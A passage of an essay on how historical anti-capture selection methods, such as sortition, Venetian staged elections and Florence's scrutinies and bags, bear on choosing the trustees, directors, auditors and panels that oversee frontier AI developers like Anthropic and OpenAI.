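# What historical anti-corruption selection mechanisms suggest for choosing stewards of frontier AI

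## What selection capture is and which remedies were tried

Selection capture happens when an outside interest or a faction gains lasting control of a supposedly independent body by controlling who sits on it. Athens, Florence, Venice, the papacy and imperial China all had offices worth buying, and each created a procedure to make them harder to buy. A small number of companies, trusts and public bodies now oversee frontier AI, meaning the most capable current AI systems and the organisations that build them, and someone must also choose who sits on those bodies.

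Capture can leave the outward form of an election intact. *Strategy and Manipulation in Medieval Elections*, by Uckelman and Uckelman, reports that eighteen bishops were elected during the ten-year reign of Richard I of England, and that fifteen of them were the king's associates or came from families with ties to his household. The paper calls this election by fiat, in which a king or emperor put forward one name and that candidate won. In *Sortition as Anti-Corruption*, the political theorist Samuel Bagg uses "capture" more broadly, for all the ways in which wealthy and powerful actors bend public policy to their own advantage. Control over appointments is the part of capture that a selection procedure can address.

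### Stewards of frontier AI

A steward of frontier AI is a person appointed to control or check a powerful AI developer on behalf of people other than its owners. Examples include the trustees of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust and the members of OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) calls the trustees financially disinterested, and they can elect a majority of the company's directors. Fortune (2025) described the OpenAI committee as a four-person panel with authority to halt the release of AI systems it finds unsafe.

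Written rules still leave that decision to the members. Under OpenAI's agreement with the California Attorney General (2025), the committee can require safety measures, including halting a release, even where the applicable risk thresholds would allow the release. Another clause requires directors to consider only the company's mission, not shareholders' financial interests, on safety and security questions. This narrows the permissible reasons for a decision, but members still have to judge how dangerous a given model is, and informed people disagree about this a great deal.

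The AI researcher Paul Christiano joined the committee in September 2026. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (2026), he wrote that he saw a meaningful risk of humans losing control of AI, catastrophically and permanently, in the very near term, and that the industry was not on track to reduce the risk to an acceptable level. A member who thought the risk remote could vote differently on the same test results. Later that month, *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* (CBS News, 2026) reported that OpenAI had decided not to release its GPT-6.1 Astra model. The decision shows that safety objections can stop a release, which gives anyone with a financial stake in a release a reason to care who the stewards are. OpenAI described the decision as its own, so it is not evidence that the committee overruled anyone.

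### Six routes to capture

Someone who wants to control a body of this kind has at least six ways to go about it.

- Buying the electors. In Colombia voters have photographed their ballots with mobile phones and sent the pictures to the person bribing them, as the political theorist Jon Elster notes in *Securities Against Misrule* (2013).
- Voting as a bloc, where a group of electors votes together for one candidate out of loyalty or for payment. In 1423 supporters of Francesco Foscari, an outsider for the post of doge (Venice's head of state), allegedly backed a candidate nobody wanted, enticed others into voting for Foscari instead and then switched, which took him from 17 votes to 26 out of 41 in a single ballot, in the account that Mowbray and Gollmann (2007) give in *Electing the Doge of Venice*.
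- Packing the pool, the pool being everyone who is eligible at the start. Venice made it harder for new families to enter its ruling council in 1297, and 70 of the 75 doges who won office under the rules of 1268 came from families with a seat in that year.
- Rigging the draw. Novgorod chose nine of its bishops and archbishops by lot between 1156 and 1471, and a dishonest lot-drawer could have settled any of those elections unless outside safeguards stopped him.
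- Members choosing their friends, a danger wherever sitting members pick new ones (co-optation). Existing trustees of Anthropic's trust select new trustees in consultation with the company, which leaves this route open without showing that anybody has used it.
- Threatening or rewarding stewards after appointment. In August 2026 one trustee left the same trust to become Anthropic's first chief global affairs officer, as Kahn (2026) reported in *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust*, and although the move is no proof of capture, it shows how a reward could arise.

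Rewards of that last kind are hard to police. Bagg argues that cash bribes and violent threats are crude tools compared with the prospect of a good job, which nobody has to spell out. Violent threats have still worked. Elster quotes a French deputy of 1789 who explained that some colleagues had voted against a second chamber because they feared for the lives of their wives and children. At the Frankfurt constituent assembly of 1848, crowds hunted unpopular members and killed two.

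Bagg also describes a form of capture that involves no wrongdoing. Officials from the same professional class tend to share habits and blind spots, which can favour wealthy interests even when nobody takes a bribe. This most resembles a packed pool, since the cause lies in who is eligible, but a rule against corruption will not prevent it.

### Four families of remedy

The simplest safeguards don't change the vote itself. Twelfth-century Pistoia made its electors swear not to collude and not to give or take bribes. Bologna and Siena required the election to be held immediately after the electors were chosen, which left little time to approach them. But an oath binds only people who mind breaking it, and four other kinds of remedy went further.

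The oldest remedy is sortition, the choice of office-holders by lot. Athens filled a council of 500 this way, and *Why lot* (Caserta, Pluchino and colleagues, 2017) traces that council to reforms of 508–507 BC. Florence adopted its own version in 1328, after a debate whose stated aim was to rid the city of factions. It elected a pool of citizens, then drew names from it. A pure draw has no electors to bribe, organise into a bloc or pressure into choosing a friend, but it also ignores every good reason for preferring one person to another. Bagg, following the political theorist Peter Stone, notes that any procedure open to good reasons is also open to bad ones, so a lot is worth using only where excluding the bad reasons matters more. A lot does not correct a packed pool, and the draw itself can be rigged.

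A staged election puts one or more temporary groups of electors, called colleges, between the pool and the winner. By 1233, Parma had a simple form in which electors were chosen by lot and then voted. Venice used a much longer form to elect its doge from 1268 until the republic fell in 1797. It had ten rounds of lots and votes, and two members of one family could not sit in the same college. Staged elections were meant to prevent bribery and bloc voting. A briber could not tell in advance whom to bribe, and no family could fill a college with its own people.

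Imperial China selected officials by written examination from about 605, under the Sui dynasty, until 1905. A major purpose was to stop great families and serving officials from filling the administration with relatives and protégés. The examinations were therefore a remedy for members choosing their friends and, to the extent that entry was open, for a packed pool.

The isolated vote, or sequestration, cuts electors off from outside contact until they decide. Its model is the papal conclave, whose rules still rest mostly on *Ubi periculum*, a decree that Pope Gregory X issued at the Council of Lyon in 1274. *Boardroom Voting* (2020) recounts that the decree regulates electors' contact with the outside world in detail and requires a majority of at least two thirds; more recent rulings also ban recording equipment. Isolation keeps out bribes and threats from outside, but it can do very little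 against a deal among the electors. Protection against such deals has to come from the two-thirds requirement, which stops a bloc with a bare majority from winning alone.

None of the four does much about rewards and threats after appointment. The usual remedy for those was rotation. Most Athenian offices lasted a year and nobody could hold the same one twice, while China rotated its officials and kept them from serving in their native provinces. Elster warns that rotation can erode competence, and that litigants who can foresee the next rotation of judges will delay a case until it comes.

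### Elster's approach

Most of these devices work by removing information, contacts or chances to bargain. In his book, Elster gives the general argument for designing institutions this way, which he borrows from the philosopher Jeremy Bentham. Bentham wrote in 1789 that the purpose of an assembly's rules is negative: to prevent whatever would stop the members from using their liberty and intelligence. Elster lists the obstacles as self-interest, passion, prejudice and bias. A designer should shield the decision from these as far as possible and then "let the chips fall where they may".

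Elster goes no further than this because of what he calls a double indeterminacy. People disagree about what counts as a good outcome, and no argument has settled the matter. Even people who agree on the outcome have no reliable theory of which institutions produce it. Elster guesses that the *Financial Times* had printed dozens of different explanations of the financial crisis, with as many remedies, each put forward with complete certainty. He thinks the usual method in economics is fundamentally misguided. As Austen-Smith (2015) explains in *Jon Elster's Securities against Misrule*, the designer starts from a fixed objective, assumes that people will misrepresent their views when they benefit from doing so, and looks for incentives that cancel the benefit.

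He also doubts that we can select good decision makers directly or weed out bad ones. He points out that trial lawyers hold opposite theories about whether old or young jurors are more lenient. He prefers to control what decision makers know and what other people can find out about them. His clearest example is the secret ballot. A buyer will pay only for a vote he can verify, so a voter who cannot prove how she voted has nothing to sell. Secrecy has to be compulsory, because a voter who has taken a bribe can hardly ask for it. Henry VIII exploited open voting in 1532, when he made the House of Commons divide physically so that he could see who opposed him, and several opponents crossed to his side.

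This means that a designer cannot promise wise stewards, but can try to prevent anyone from bribing or intimidating the people who choose them. However, Elster writes mainly about democratic decisions by ordinary citizens and says that he deals with expert bodies only occasionally. A committee that judges the safety of AI models needs expertise, so his approach is more useful for protecting the electors than for deciding whom they should elect.

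In *Institutional Cures For Cognitive Ailments*, the constitutional lawyer Nick Barber raises a deeper objection, that nobody can tell a distortion from a legitimate influence without some view of what the body is for. A disabled legislator has a personal interest in a law against disability discrimination, and may also understand the subject better than anyone else in the chamber. Elster can leave the purpose of juries unstated because it is so widely agreed, but there is less agreement about the purpose of legislatures, and AI stewards look more like legislatures in this respect. Long-standing fear of AI catastrophe, or long-standing enthusiasm for AI, might count as a bias or as a qualification, depending on what one thinks a steward should do. Elster's method survives this objection in part, because bribes and threats are distortions on almost any view of the job.

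### What historical cases can show

The cases are few and not a fair sample. Elections like Parma's, in which lots were drawn before a vote, spread across northern Italy in the twelfth and thirteenth centuries, but Venice's version is the one that lasted until the Napoleonic era and the one people remember. The other cities suggest that the procedure was not enough by itself to ensure its survival, so looking only at Venice would make such procedures seem more durable than they were.

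Venice had other advantages, including a lagoon that made it hard to invade. In *What is a good doge?*, Merelo (2022) attributes the republic's survival to innovation, commercial cunning, colonies and legal stability, and says only that part of the success might be due to its form of government. He also finds that a fairly small set of families monopolised that government, and a closed ruling class may have kept the peace for reasons unrelated to ballots. Mowbray and Gollmann, who think well of the election procedure, claim only that its properties "may have contributed" to stability. They also note that the doge had to pay state expenses from his own pocket, and that strict laws limited what he could do and stopped him profiting from office. Some of the calm around his election may therefore reflect how little there was to win. There is more to gain from power over Anthropic, which investors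 valued at $965 billion in May 2026, according to Kahn.

Evidence of what happened in practice is also scarce. Uckelman and Uckelman found that medieval reports focus on who won and give little detail about how. Aeneas Sylvius Piccolomini, later Pope Pius II, remarked that in his years at the papal court he had never seen an election that followed canon law. A statute is much better evidence of what its drafters feared than of what they achieved. Caserta and colleagues say that the lot reduced factionalism in Athens and Florence, citing declarations of purpose and a plausible mechanism, that rapid turnover made it hard for office-holders to trade favours. They don't compare Athens and Florence with similar cities that did not use the lot.

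The cases are more useful as a record of how procedures fail. The vote-switching story of 1423 points to a real weakness in taking repeated ballots on one candidate at a time, even if Foscari's enemies embellished it. Some properties of a procedure can also be calculated without historical evidence. Mowbray and Gollmann can calculate the probability that a minority's candidate becomes doge from the Venetian rules and an assumption about how factions vote.

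## Who appoints the people who control frontier AI today

No government or electorate chooses the people who run the leading AI developers. At Anthropic and OpenAI, a body with a public mission appoints most or all of the company's directors, and the members of that body choose their own successors. At Google, Meta and SpaceX, the founders' votes largely decide who sits on the board. Members of public expert panels on AI are chosen more openly, but these panels mainly advise.

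### Anthropic's trust

Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust gets its power over the board from one share of a special class, Class T, which carries no claim on profits. Under the terms Anthropic filed in October 2026, the trust can also remove the directors it elects. *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026), citing the final prospectus from November, reports that the trust now elects four of the seven directors and that one of those four seats needs an additional approval.

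The trust has five seats, one of which was vacant when Anthropic filed that prospectus. Sitting trustees appoint new ones by majority vote, so three votes are enough when four trustees are in office. Trustees serve one-year terms, with no limit on renewals. They must give advance notice of an appointment to the board's Nominating and Governance Committee, whose members include Daniela Amodei, the company's president and one of its founders. Nasdaq normally requires such a committee to be independent. *Who controls powerful AI?*, by the Reuters reporters Dastin and Kerber on KSL, explains that the trust's power over the board makes Anthropic a "controlled company", which exempts it from that requirement and so allows an executive to sit on the committee. The notice gives her time to argue against a choice, though not the power to veto it.

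Trustees serve one-year terms, as most Athenian officials did, but unlike those officials they can serve again. A trustee who wants to stay therefore has a reason to remain on good terms with whoever decides on renewals each year, presumably the other trustees.

Kahn lists the four current trustees: Neil "Buddy" Shah, who runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative and chairs the trust; Richard Fontaine, head of a national security think tank; Ben Bernanke, the former chair of the US Federal Reserve; and Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard astrophysicist who joined in October 2026. Anthropic's filing puts AI safety first among the kinds of expertise trustees should have, yet none of the four made a career in it. The blogger Mowshowitz (2026) concludes in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the trust looks like a body for good governance, not AI safety. The trustees have to judge whether a prospective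 director understands the danger, and without a background in AI safety they will depend on advice from others, including the company.

The trust also spent part of 2026 without a majority on the board. *Anthropic's corporate structure*, by the pseudonymous writer loops (2026), uses the charter then in force to identify who elected each director. Jay Kreps resigned from one of the trust's four seats in May, and the trust had still not replaced him in early October, which left three directors elected by the trust and three by the shareholders. Under that charter, the chief executive, Dario Amodei, could break a tie as long as he had no conflict of interest. The vacancy therefore gave the deciding vote to the person the trust's directors were there to supervise. The charter predates the public offering, and the tie-break may not have survived it, but any body that appoints four of seven directors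 loses its majority with a single vacancy.

The trustees' powers beyond choosing directors are less clear. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) notes that the October filing expressly denies them any authority over daily management or strategy. *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (Bilanz, 2026), a German version of a Wall Street Journal report, says the trust can block important decisions. The two accounts are probably compatible. Loops notes that Anthropic must warn the trust before certain actions, such as transferring a sufficiently capable model to someone else, and infers that the trust could then act through its directors. If so, the trustees' power depends on how well they choose those directors.

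### The founders' share

Anthropic's seven co-founders control the election of the three directors whom the trust does not choose. In September 2026 the company asked its shareholders to approve a special class of stock for the co-founders, according to The Information's *Anthropic Seeks Palantir-Style Voting Control for Seven Co-Founders Ahead of IPO*. The result is a single Class F share, held by a company that the seven own together. It carries 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters, including the election of those three directors. Ordinary Class A shares, the kind the public can buy, split the remaining 49.9% regardless of how many exist.

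*Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) explains how the founders vote the share they control jointly. A majority of them decides the vote, and if they cannot agree, the share follows the split among Class A votes. The share disappears once fewer than three of the seven founders have remained in their joint company for 90 days. Until then, the founders keep control even if they give away almost all their other stock, and each has pledged to give away 80%. Each also owns about 240 million Class A shares, so together they actually hold more than 50.1% of the general vote. *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026) adds that Dario Amodei votes the shares of two charities.

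Seven people could therefore fill the entire board of a company that has raised more than $100 billion from investors. Four founders can fill three seats, and three trustees can fill the other four if the trustees elect directors by simple majority, as they elect each other. By comparison, Venice used 41 electors in the last stage of choosing a doge.

The structure closes one route to capture, because a supplier cannot use its stake to gain a seat on the board. By Zinner's figures, Amazon and Google own 14.6% and 13.4% of Anthropic after the offering, but they hold Class N shares, which have no vote on general matters. The seven companies that bought stock privately alongside the offering also hold Class N shares, and five of them already sell Anthropic chips or computing capacity. Suppliers may still have influence through contracts, since several also finance Anthropic on conditions such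 as delivery milestones. Zinner adds that the existence of these contractual rights does not show that anyone has used them to apply pressure.

Anthropic has also planned for the founders' departure. When the Class F share lapses, the board will divide into three groups of similar size whose members serve three-year terms. Companies once favoured this arrangement as a defence against hostile takeovers, because a buyer cannot replace the whole board in one election. Many large American companies have since dropped it, on the grounds that it makes directors less responsive to shareholders. A trust that wants to limit investors' influence presumably sees that as an advantage.

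### Can anyone overrule the trust?

Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust and its powers can legally be changed, but the exact conditions have varied over time and outside accounts of them disagree. The Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023) describes three ways to make a change. The trustees and shareholders could agree to it. The trustees and directors could also agree to it, but only before the trust gained the power to elect a majority of the board. Finally, a supermajority of shareholders could act without the trustees' consent, as a failsafe against the trustees.

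*Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* argues that if shareholders can amend or abolish the trust, its independence depends on how large a supermajority they need and who holds the votes. Anthropic had published neither. A Longterm Wiki entry that has had only an automated check gives an earlier threshold of 75% of voting power, excluding some classes of stock. It also mentions an alternative route that requires separate majorities of the founders and of preferred shareholders.

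Loops found no shareholder override in the charter of September 2026. Converting the trust's share into ordinary stock required the trust's consent and supermajorities of several classes of stock. Loops concluded that any way of dissolving the trust had to be in the trust agreement, which was not public. Three weeks later, Mowshowitz read the full October filing and reported that the founders can overrule the trust if the employees join them. That would explain Class E, another class of stock, which goes to employees other than the co-founders and votes only on limited matters.

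The current threshold is also said to be 85% of the voting power, but none of these accounts confirms that figure, so it is safer to treat it as unverified. If the test is some large share of the general vote, the founders' share would need another 24.9 points to reach 75%, or about half of all Class A votes, and another 34.9 points to reach 85%, or about 70% of them. All Class A votes together come to 49.9%, which is short of either threshold. The failsafe once belonged to shareholders in general, but under such a test it would now work only if the founders agreed to use it.

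So outside investors probably cannot get rid of the trust by themselves. The founders are best placed to do it, although the trust is meant to check their company. The law professor Kevin Frazier, interviewed in *As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026), could not find an explicit rule in the prospectus about who has the final say on releasing a powerful but possibly dangerous model, which is the decision the whole structure exists for. Anthropic has at least considered what happens if the trust's share ends up with someone who is not committed to its mission. The directors would still have to follow the charter's provisions on public benefit.

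### Departures from the trust and the argument about its design

Of the five original trustees, only Shah remains. Jason Matheny left in December 2023 to avoid possible conflicts with his work at the RAND Corporation, a policy research institute, and Paul Christiano left in April 2024 for a post at the US government's AI Safety Institute. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* covers both departures. Kanika Bahl and Zachary Robinson stepped down around January 2026, when Anthropic announced former California Supreme Court justice Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar as a new trustee. Cuéllar left seven months later to work for the company.

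Cuéllar's move is the hardest to reconcile with the trust's purpose. The main guarantee of the trustees' independence is that they have no financial stake in the company, and Cuéllar gained one when it hired him. Matheny's departure, by contrast, was consistent with that independence, because he gave up his seat to avoid a conflict of interest.

Anthropic defends the design in *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* by explaining that it wanted to insulate trustees from any financial interest, so that they could weigh the public's interests alongside those of shareholders. There is a good argument for letting such people choose their successors, since shareholders would probably choose trustees who protect the share price, and executives would be choosing their own overseers. As for the founders' share, Anthropic's filing calls the seven "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission". The claim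 is more plausible for people who have pledged to give away most of their equity than for ordinary investors, although 20% of a founder's stake in Anthropic is still an enormous fortune.

Some critics complain that the founders and the trust leave public shareholders with hardly any say. Anthropic does not dispute this, and warns Class A holders in its filing that they "generally will not be able to affect the outcome" of shareholder votes. Other critics doubt that the trust is independent enough of the company. Frazier calls the choice of five trustees "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals", and notes that the founders took part in selecting the first ones. Their involvement could have protected the mission or weakened the trust's independence. Because trustees choose new trustees, the founders' influence may also continue after the first trustees leave.

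The second complaint is more serious because the trust is meant to restrain the company. No public case shows it forcing a decision on the company that the founders opposed, though it may well be using its powers properly in private. Until such a case emerges, the only evidence of its independence is its rules, which outsiders have been able to read only in part.

### OpenAI's board in 2023 and now

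In 2023 a nonprofit board controlled OpenAI, and no investor could outvote it. On 17 November the board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, stating that he had not been "consistently candid" with it. Investors pressed for his return, and more than 700 of about 770 employees signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, which had offered to hire them. Four days after the dismissal, Altman returned under a deal that replaced most of the directors who had removed him. The new board consisted of Bret Taylor, Larry Summers and Adam D'Angelo, the only member who stayed on from the old board.

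The board had the legal right to do what it did, but that right gave it little power in practice. A company whose main asset is its staff can lose most of its value in a week if they leave, and the directors had no way to stop them. Many employees also had money at stake, because a sale of their shares at a very high valuation was pending. A better method of choosing directors would not have solved this, because the pressure came after they were appointed. But the pressure also led to a change in who held the seats, so it ended up affecting selection too.

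The episode is weaker evidence about safety oversight than people often suppose. Stokel-Walker notes that an independent review attributed the dismissal to a breakdown in trust, not concerns about AI safety. The staff may also have been right that the directors handled it badly. A board that dismissed a chief executive over a clearly dangerous model, and explained why, might have kept more staff support.

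If Mowshowitz has read the filing correctly, Anthropic's founders and employees can together overrule its trust by a formal vote. At OpenAI, a similar alliance of a chief executive and his staff needed threats and four days of chaos to get the same result. A formal vote has a known threshold, so Anthropic's arrangement may make this outcome more orderly, but it may also make it easier to achieve.

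In October 2025 OpenAI turned its commercial operations into a public benefit corporation under a nonprofit, the OpenAI Foundation. The foundation owns 26% of the company but can appoint and remove all of its directors. The foundation has no shareholders or voting members, so its own board elects new board members. The attorneys general of California and Delaware can take a charity's directors to court, and in 2025 they used that power to negotiate conditions on the restructuring, but they do not appoint the directors.

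OpenAI thus relies on co-optation, as Anthropic's trust does, but its overseers are closer to the company. Many of the foundation's directors also sit on the commercial board. Ellen Aprill, a specialist in nonprofit law, told Stokel-Walker that with this overlap "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits". She still thinks the settlement is stronger than earlier proposals, under which the nonprofit would mostly have given out grants. Two foundation directors are exceptions to the overlap. Zico Kolter, who chairs the Safety and Security Committee, serves only on the foundation's board, and Christiano, the former Anthropic trustee, attends the commercial board as a non-voting observer.

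Those exceptions matter because of how OpenAI decides on releases. An internal group assesses a model's risks and recommends safeguards, and then Altman, or someone he designates, decides whether the model is safe enough. The committee can halt the release, but otherwise the decision rests with the chief executive, whom the last independent-minded board failed to remove. Whether the committee would hold out against a determined Altman depends on whether the other foundation directors, who choose one another, would back it.

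### Google, Meta and SpaceX

The other large American developers have no counterpart to the trust or the foundation. Larry Page and Sergey Brin, who founded Google, hold about half the votes in its parent company, Alphabet, through shares with ten votes each. Mark Zuckerberg holds a majority at Meta, and Elon Musk does at SpaceX, which has owned the AI developer xAI since February 2026. In practice, these founders can choose the boards that are supposed to supervise management, and Zuckerberg and Musk are also their companies' chief executives.

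This is common in the industry. Lichtenberg cites figures from the finance professor Jay Ritter showing that 15 of the 31 technology companies that went public in the United States in 2025 had more than one class of stock. The trust sets Anthropic apart, since its founders' share is a fairly ordinary device with unusual terms. Google came closer than the other two to having something like the trust. DeepMind, the AI laboratory it bought in 2014, spent years negotiating for a more independent legal structure, but Google ended the talks in 2021.

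An outsider who wants to influence one of these companies has to persuade the one or two people who already hold power, since there is no selection procedure to corrupt. Because so few people hold power, a founder who changes his mind about safety, in either direction, can get the board to follow him.

### Auditors and public panels

Governments have begun to add outside checks. Under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments from September 2026, six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) have agreed to hire outside auditors by 31 December, as Reuters reported that month in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. Because the companies do the hiring, each one picks its own auditor and normally pays the bill, which gives an auditor who hopes to keep the client a reason to be lenient. The commitments could reduce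 this problem by having someone else assign the auditors or by making auditors hard to dismiss, but the reported terms do neither.

No company has a part in choosing the European Union's scientific panel on AI. The EU's AI Act requires the European Commission to select experts to advise its AI Office and warn it about general-purpose models that may pose systemic risks. Candidates must have current scientific or technical expertise and be independent of any AI provider. In 2025, the Commission invited applications for up to 60 places with renewable two-year terms. However, the Commission is choosing people whose warnings might embarrass it, and the independence rule excludes many of those who know frontier models best from working on them.

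The United Nations gave its member states the final decision on who would sit on its AI panel. In August 2025, the General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, whose 40 members serve for three years in a personal capacity. No more than two may share a nationality or an affiliation. The Secretary-General held an open call, which drew more than 2,600 candidates, and recommended exactly 40. The Assembly approved the list in February 2026 by 117 votes to 2, with the United States voting against.

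The vote somewhat resembles the medieval elections in which a king put forward a single name. Governments could accept or reject the list, but the Secretary-General's office chose the names on it. The limits on nationality and affiliation prevent any one country or employer from filling the panel, much as Venice kept two members of a family out of the same college. The panel is weak as a steward because it assesses evidence and writes reports but has no power over any developer. That lack of power may be why its members could come from such an open process.

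### The appointments compared

The last column of the table is a judgement about where each arrangement is weakest, and does not imply that anyone has exploited it.

| Body | Who appoints | Term | Who can remove members | Most exposed route to capture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's trust | Sitting trustees, after notice to a company committee | One year, renewable without limit | Presumably fellow trustees, by not renewing | Members choosing their friends |
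| Anthropic's board, four seats | The trust | Presumably one year; three once the founders' share lapses | The trust | Threats or rewards after appointment |
| Anthropic's board, three seats | Shareholders, with the founders holding a majority | Same as above | Shareholders, on the same votes | Bloc voting, which the founders' share makes permanent |
| OpenAI Foundation's board | Sitting directors | Unclear | Fellow directors | Threats after appointment, as in 2023 |
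| OpenAI's commercial board | The foundation | Unclear | The foundation | A packed pool, since many directors sit on both boards |
| Boards of Alphabet, Meta and SpaceX | Shareholders, with founders holding about half the votes or more | One year at Alphabet and Meta | Shareholders, on the same votes | None needed, as the founders already decide |
| Auditors under the White House Accord | The company under audit | Length of the contract | The company under audit | Rewards after appointment, in the form of repeat business |
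| EU scientific panel | The European Commission, after an open call | Two years, renewable | The Commission, by not renewing | A packed pool, since few experts on frontier models lack industry ties |
| UN scientific panel | The General Assembly, from the Secretary-General's list | Three years | Unclear | A packed pool, through control of the list |

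## Deciding who is eligible

The United Nations let its member states vote on its AI panel, but only on names that the Secretary-General's office had already picked. Choosing by lot has the same weakness, because even a fair draw can give a faction what it wants if the faction decides whose names go in.

Adding a few names to a small pool can greatly raise a company's chance of controlling a panel, even if nobody tampers with the random draw. Suppose an official draws five stewards from a pool of 40 experts, 8 of whom would side with the company they oversee. Those 8 have just under a 5% chance of filling a majority of the seats. If the company gets 12 more friendly experts added to the pool, the chance of a friendly majority rises to 28%. In a pool of 4,000 where one in five is friendly, that chance is about 6%, and adding 12 more friendly experts barely changes it.

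### Florence's bags

From 1328 Florence drew most of its office-holders by lot. The most important sat in three bodies. The Signoria, made up of eight priors and a standard-bearer of justice, governed for two months at a time. Two advisory colleges, of 12 and 16 men, served terms of three and four months respectively. Together they had about 150 openings a year. *Wealth Accumulation and Institutional Capture* (Belloc, Drago and colleagues, 2022) describes how men reached these offices once the system had settled in the 1340s.

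Neighbourhood and guild committees nominated candidates. A commission then voted on each one in a "scrutiny", which the city tried to hold about every five years. The current members of the three bodies sat on the commission, along with 80 prominent citizens they had picked. Belloc and colleagues report that a majority was enough for approval, but *Random Selection, Republican Self-Government, and Deliberative Democracy* (Sintomer, 2010) gives two thirds, so the rule may have varied.

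Officials put slips with the approved names into leather bags. Each office, neighbourhood and class of guild had its own bag, so neither one district nor the great merchants could win the whole government in a draw. According to Brown University's *Brief Historical Overview*, the bags stayed in a locked chest in the sacristy of the church of Santa Croce. Every two months the chest went to the government palace, where a notary drew the names of the next Signoria in front of the sitting one.

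The notary then checked each name against a list of bans. A man who had just finished a term could not return to the same office for 12 months or enter another of the top offices for four months, and his relatives had to wait eight months. Tax debtors could not serve. Priors had to be at least 30 and the standard-bearer at least 40. Most names failed these checks. Between 1393 and 1479, it took 34,546 draws to fill 10,375 terms. In Brown University's *RDRAW Codes for the Tre Maggiori and Guild Elections*, which covers a longer period, 19,109 of the names drawn for the top offices belonged to people who were too young, and 13,813 to people who had died.

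These bans limited how much one family could gain from a run of luck, and applying them took little judgement. Most of the political selection happened in the scrutiny, which was a matter of opinion.

### Who got into the bags

Klapisch-Zuber (2004), in *Les acteurs politiques de la Florence communale (1350-1430)*, gathers the surviving figures for the top offices.

| Scrutiny | Men nominated | Men approved | Share approved |
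|---|---|---|---|
| 1343 | 3,446 | Under a tenth | Under 10% |
| 1382 | About 5,000 | About 860 | 17% |
| 1391 | About 6,300 | 677 | 11% |
| 1411 | About 5,200 | 1,069 | 21% |
| 1433 | About 6,300 | 2,084 | 33% |

Sintomer puts the number approved in 1343 much higher, at around 800, but most nominees failed by his figure too. The bags held about a thousand names and there were 150 openings a year, so an approved man who lived long enough had a good chance of eventually being drawn. The harder step was getting the commission's approval. Sintomer therefore describes Florentine "elections" as top-down, a kind of co-optation of worthy citizens by the political elite.

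The commission could change the government's make-up without changing the lottery. In 1382, members of the minor guilds, mostly artisans and small shopkeepers, were 29% of the nominees and 35% of the men approved. A more popular regime fell that year, and the wealthier guilds ran the city from then on. By 1411, minor guildsmen were still 26% of the nominees but only 17% of the men approved.

From about 1387 officials also narrowed the draw itself by filling half of the major guilds' priorships from a special small bag, the *borsellino*, which held the names of men thought loyal to the group in power. Brown University's editors point out that officials had to draw fewer names from this bag to find an eligible man, as one would expect if someone had checked the names beforehand.

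### How the Medici kept the lottery

The Medici therefore inherited most of their methods. Cosimo de' Medici was a banker who became the republic's largest lender during its wars of the 1420s. In 1433 a government drawn by lot, with members close to the rival Albizzi family, exiled him. A year later the lot produced a Signoria that favoured him. It called an assembly, which set up a special commission that recalled Cosimo and exiled the head of the Albizzi. Both his exile and his return had depended on who was drawn, so he had good reason to control future draws.

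His supporters kept the lottery but held a new scrutiny, made new bags and relied on the *accoppiatori*, the officials in charge of the bags, to decide in advance who could be drawn. According to Brown University's account, the accoppiatori did not do this every year, and the offices may at times have been filled *a mano*, "by hand", which amounted to appointment. The public draw could go on as before, since an official who left only a few acceptable names in a bag had already made the choice. Cosimo himself seldom held office.

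The number of slips in a bag was a poor guide to how open the selection was. Belloc and colleagues note that under the Medici the bags also filled up with the names of people who could not yet serve, as a signal that they might belong to the elite one day. Florentine fathers had long entered their under-age sons. *Online Tratte of Office Holders 1282-1532* (Herlihy, Litchfield and colleagues, 2000) reproduces a slip from 1431 that names Zanobi Strozzi, who was 19. Names like his made the bag fuller without adding competition for the people who could actually be chosen.

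Before the Medici, a new scrutiny did not cancel earlier approvals, and officials often merged old bags with new ones. As a result, whoever controlled one scrutiny could not immediately get rid of people whom an earlier commission had approved. This was also partly why the notary kept drawing the names of dead men. Under the Medici, entirely new bags replaced the old ones, so the number of dead men drawn fell sharply.

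The historian John Najemy and others consider the draws random until the late 1420s. Belloc and colleagues found support for this view by testing whether a man's surname predicted how often his name was drawn. Between 1393 and 1426, only three families with a known allegiance were drawn unusually often, one close to the Medici and two opposed to them. Between 1427 and 1456, every such family belonged to the Medici network. That was still true after 1457, and every family of known allegiance that was drawn unusually few times had opposed the Medici.

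This is strong evidence of capture, but it can't separate the effect of the accoppiatori from other causes. The middle period starts seven years before Cosimo's return, and exile also removed some opponents from politics altogether, regardless of whose names were in the bags.

Measuring how widely the system spread offices would not have revealed the Medici's capture of it. Power was, if anything, slightly less concentrated under them than before. About a fifth of the seats in the three decades after 1427 went to 145 families that had held none of the top offices since at least 1393. These families were richer on average than the established ones, and a new wealth tax had made them want a say in how the city spent their money. Belloc and colleagues, following the historian Nicolai Rubinstein, think the Medici let them in deliberately to win their support. Newcomers who owe their place to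 a patron can be more useful to him than old families with their own following.

Holding office also became linked to wealth. Before 1427, men who were lucky in the lottery for office ended up no richer than other candidates. By 1457, each extra term was associated with a position almost three percentiles higher in the city's wealth ranking, and by 1480 the difference was four and a half percentiles. Since the later draws were not random, these figures can't prove that office caused the wealth. But the records of 159 loans to the republic suggest one way it could have. Lenders of all factions earned roughly the same interest before 1434, but in 1440–41 the Medici's allies earned more.

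### Venice closes its council

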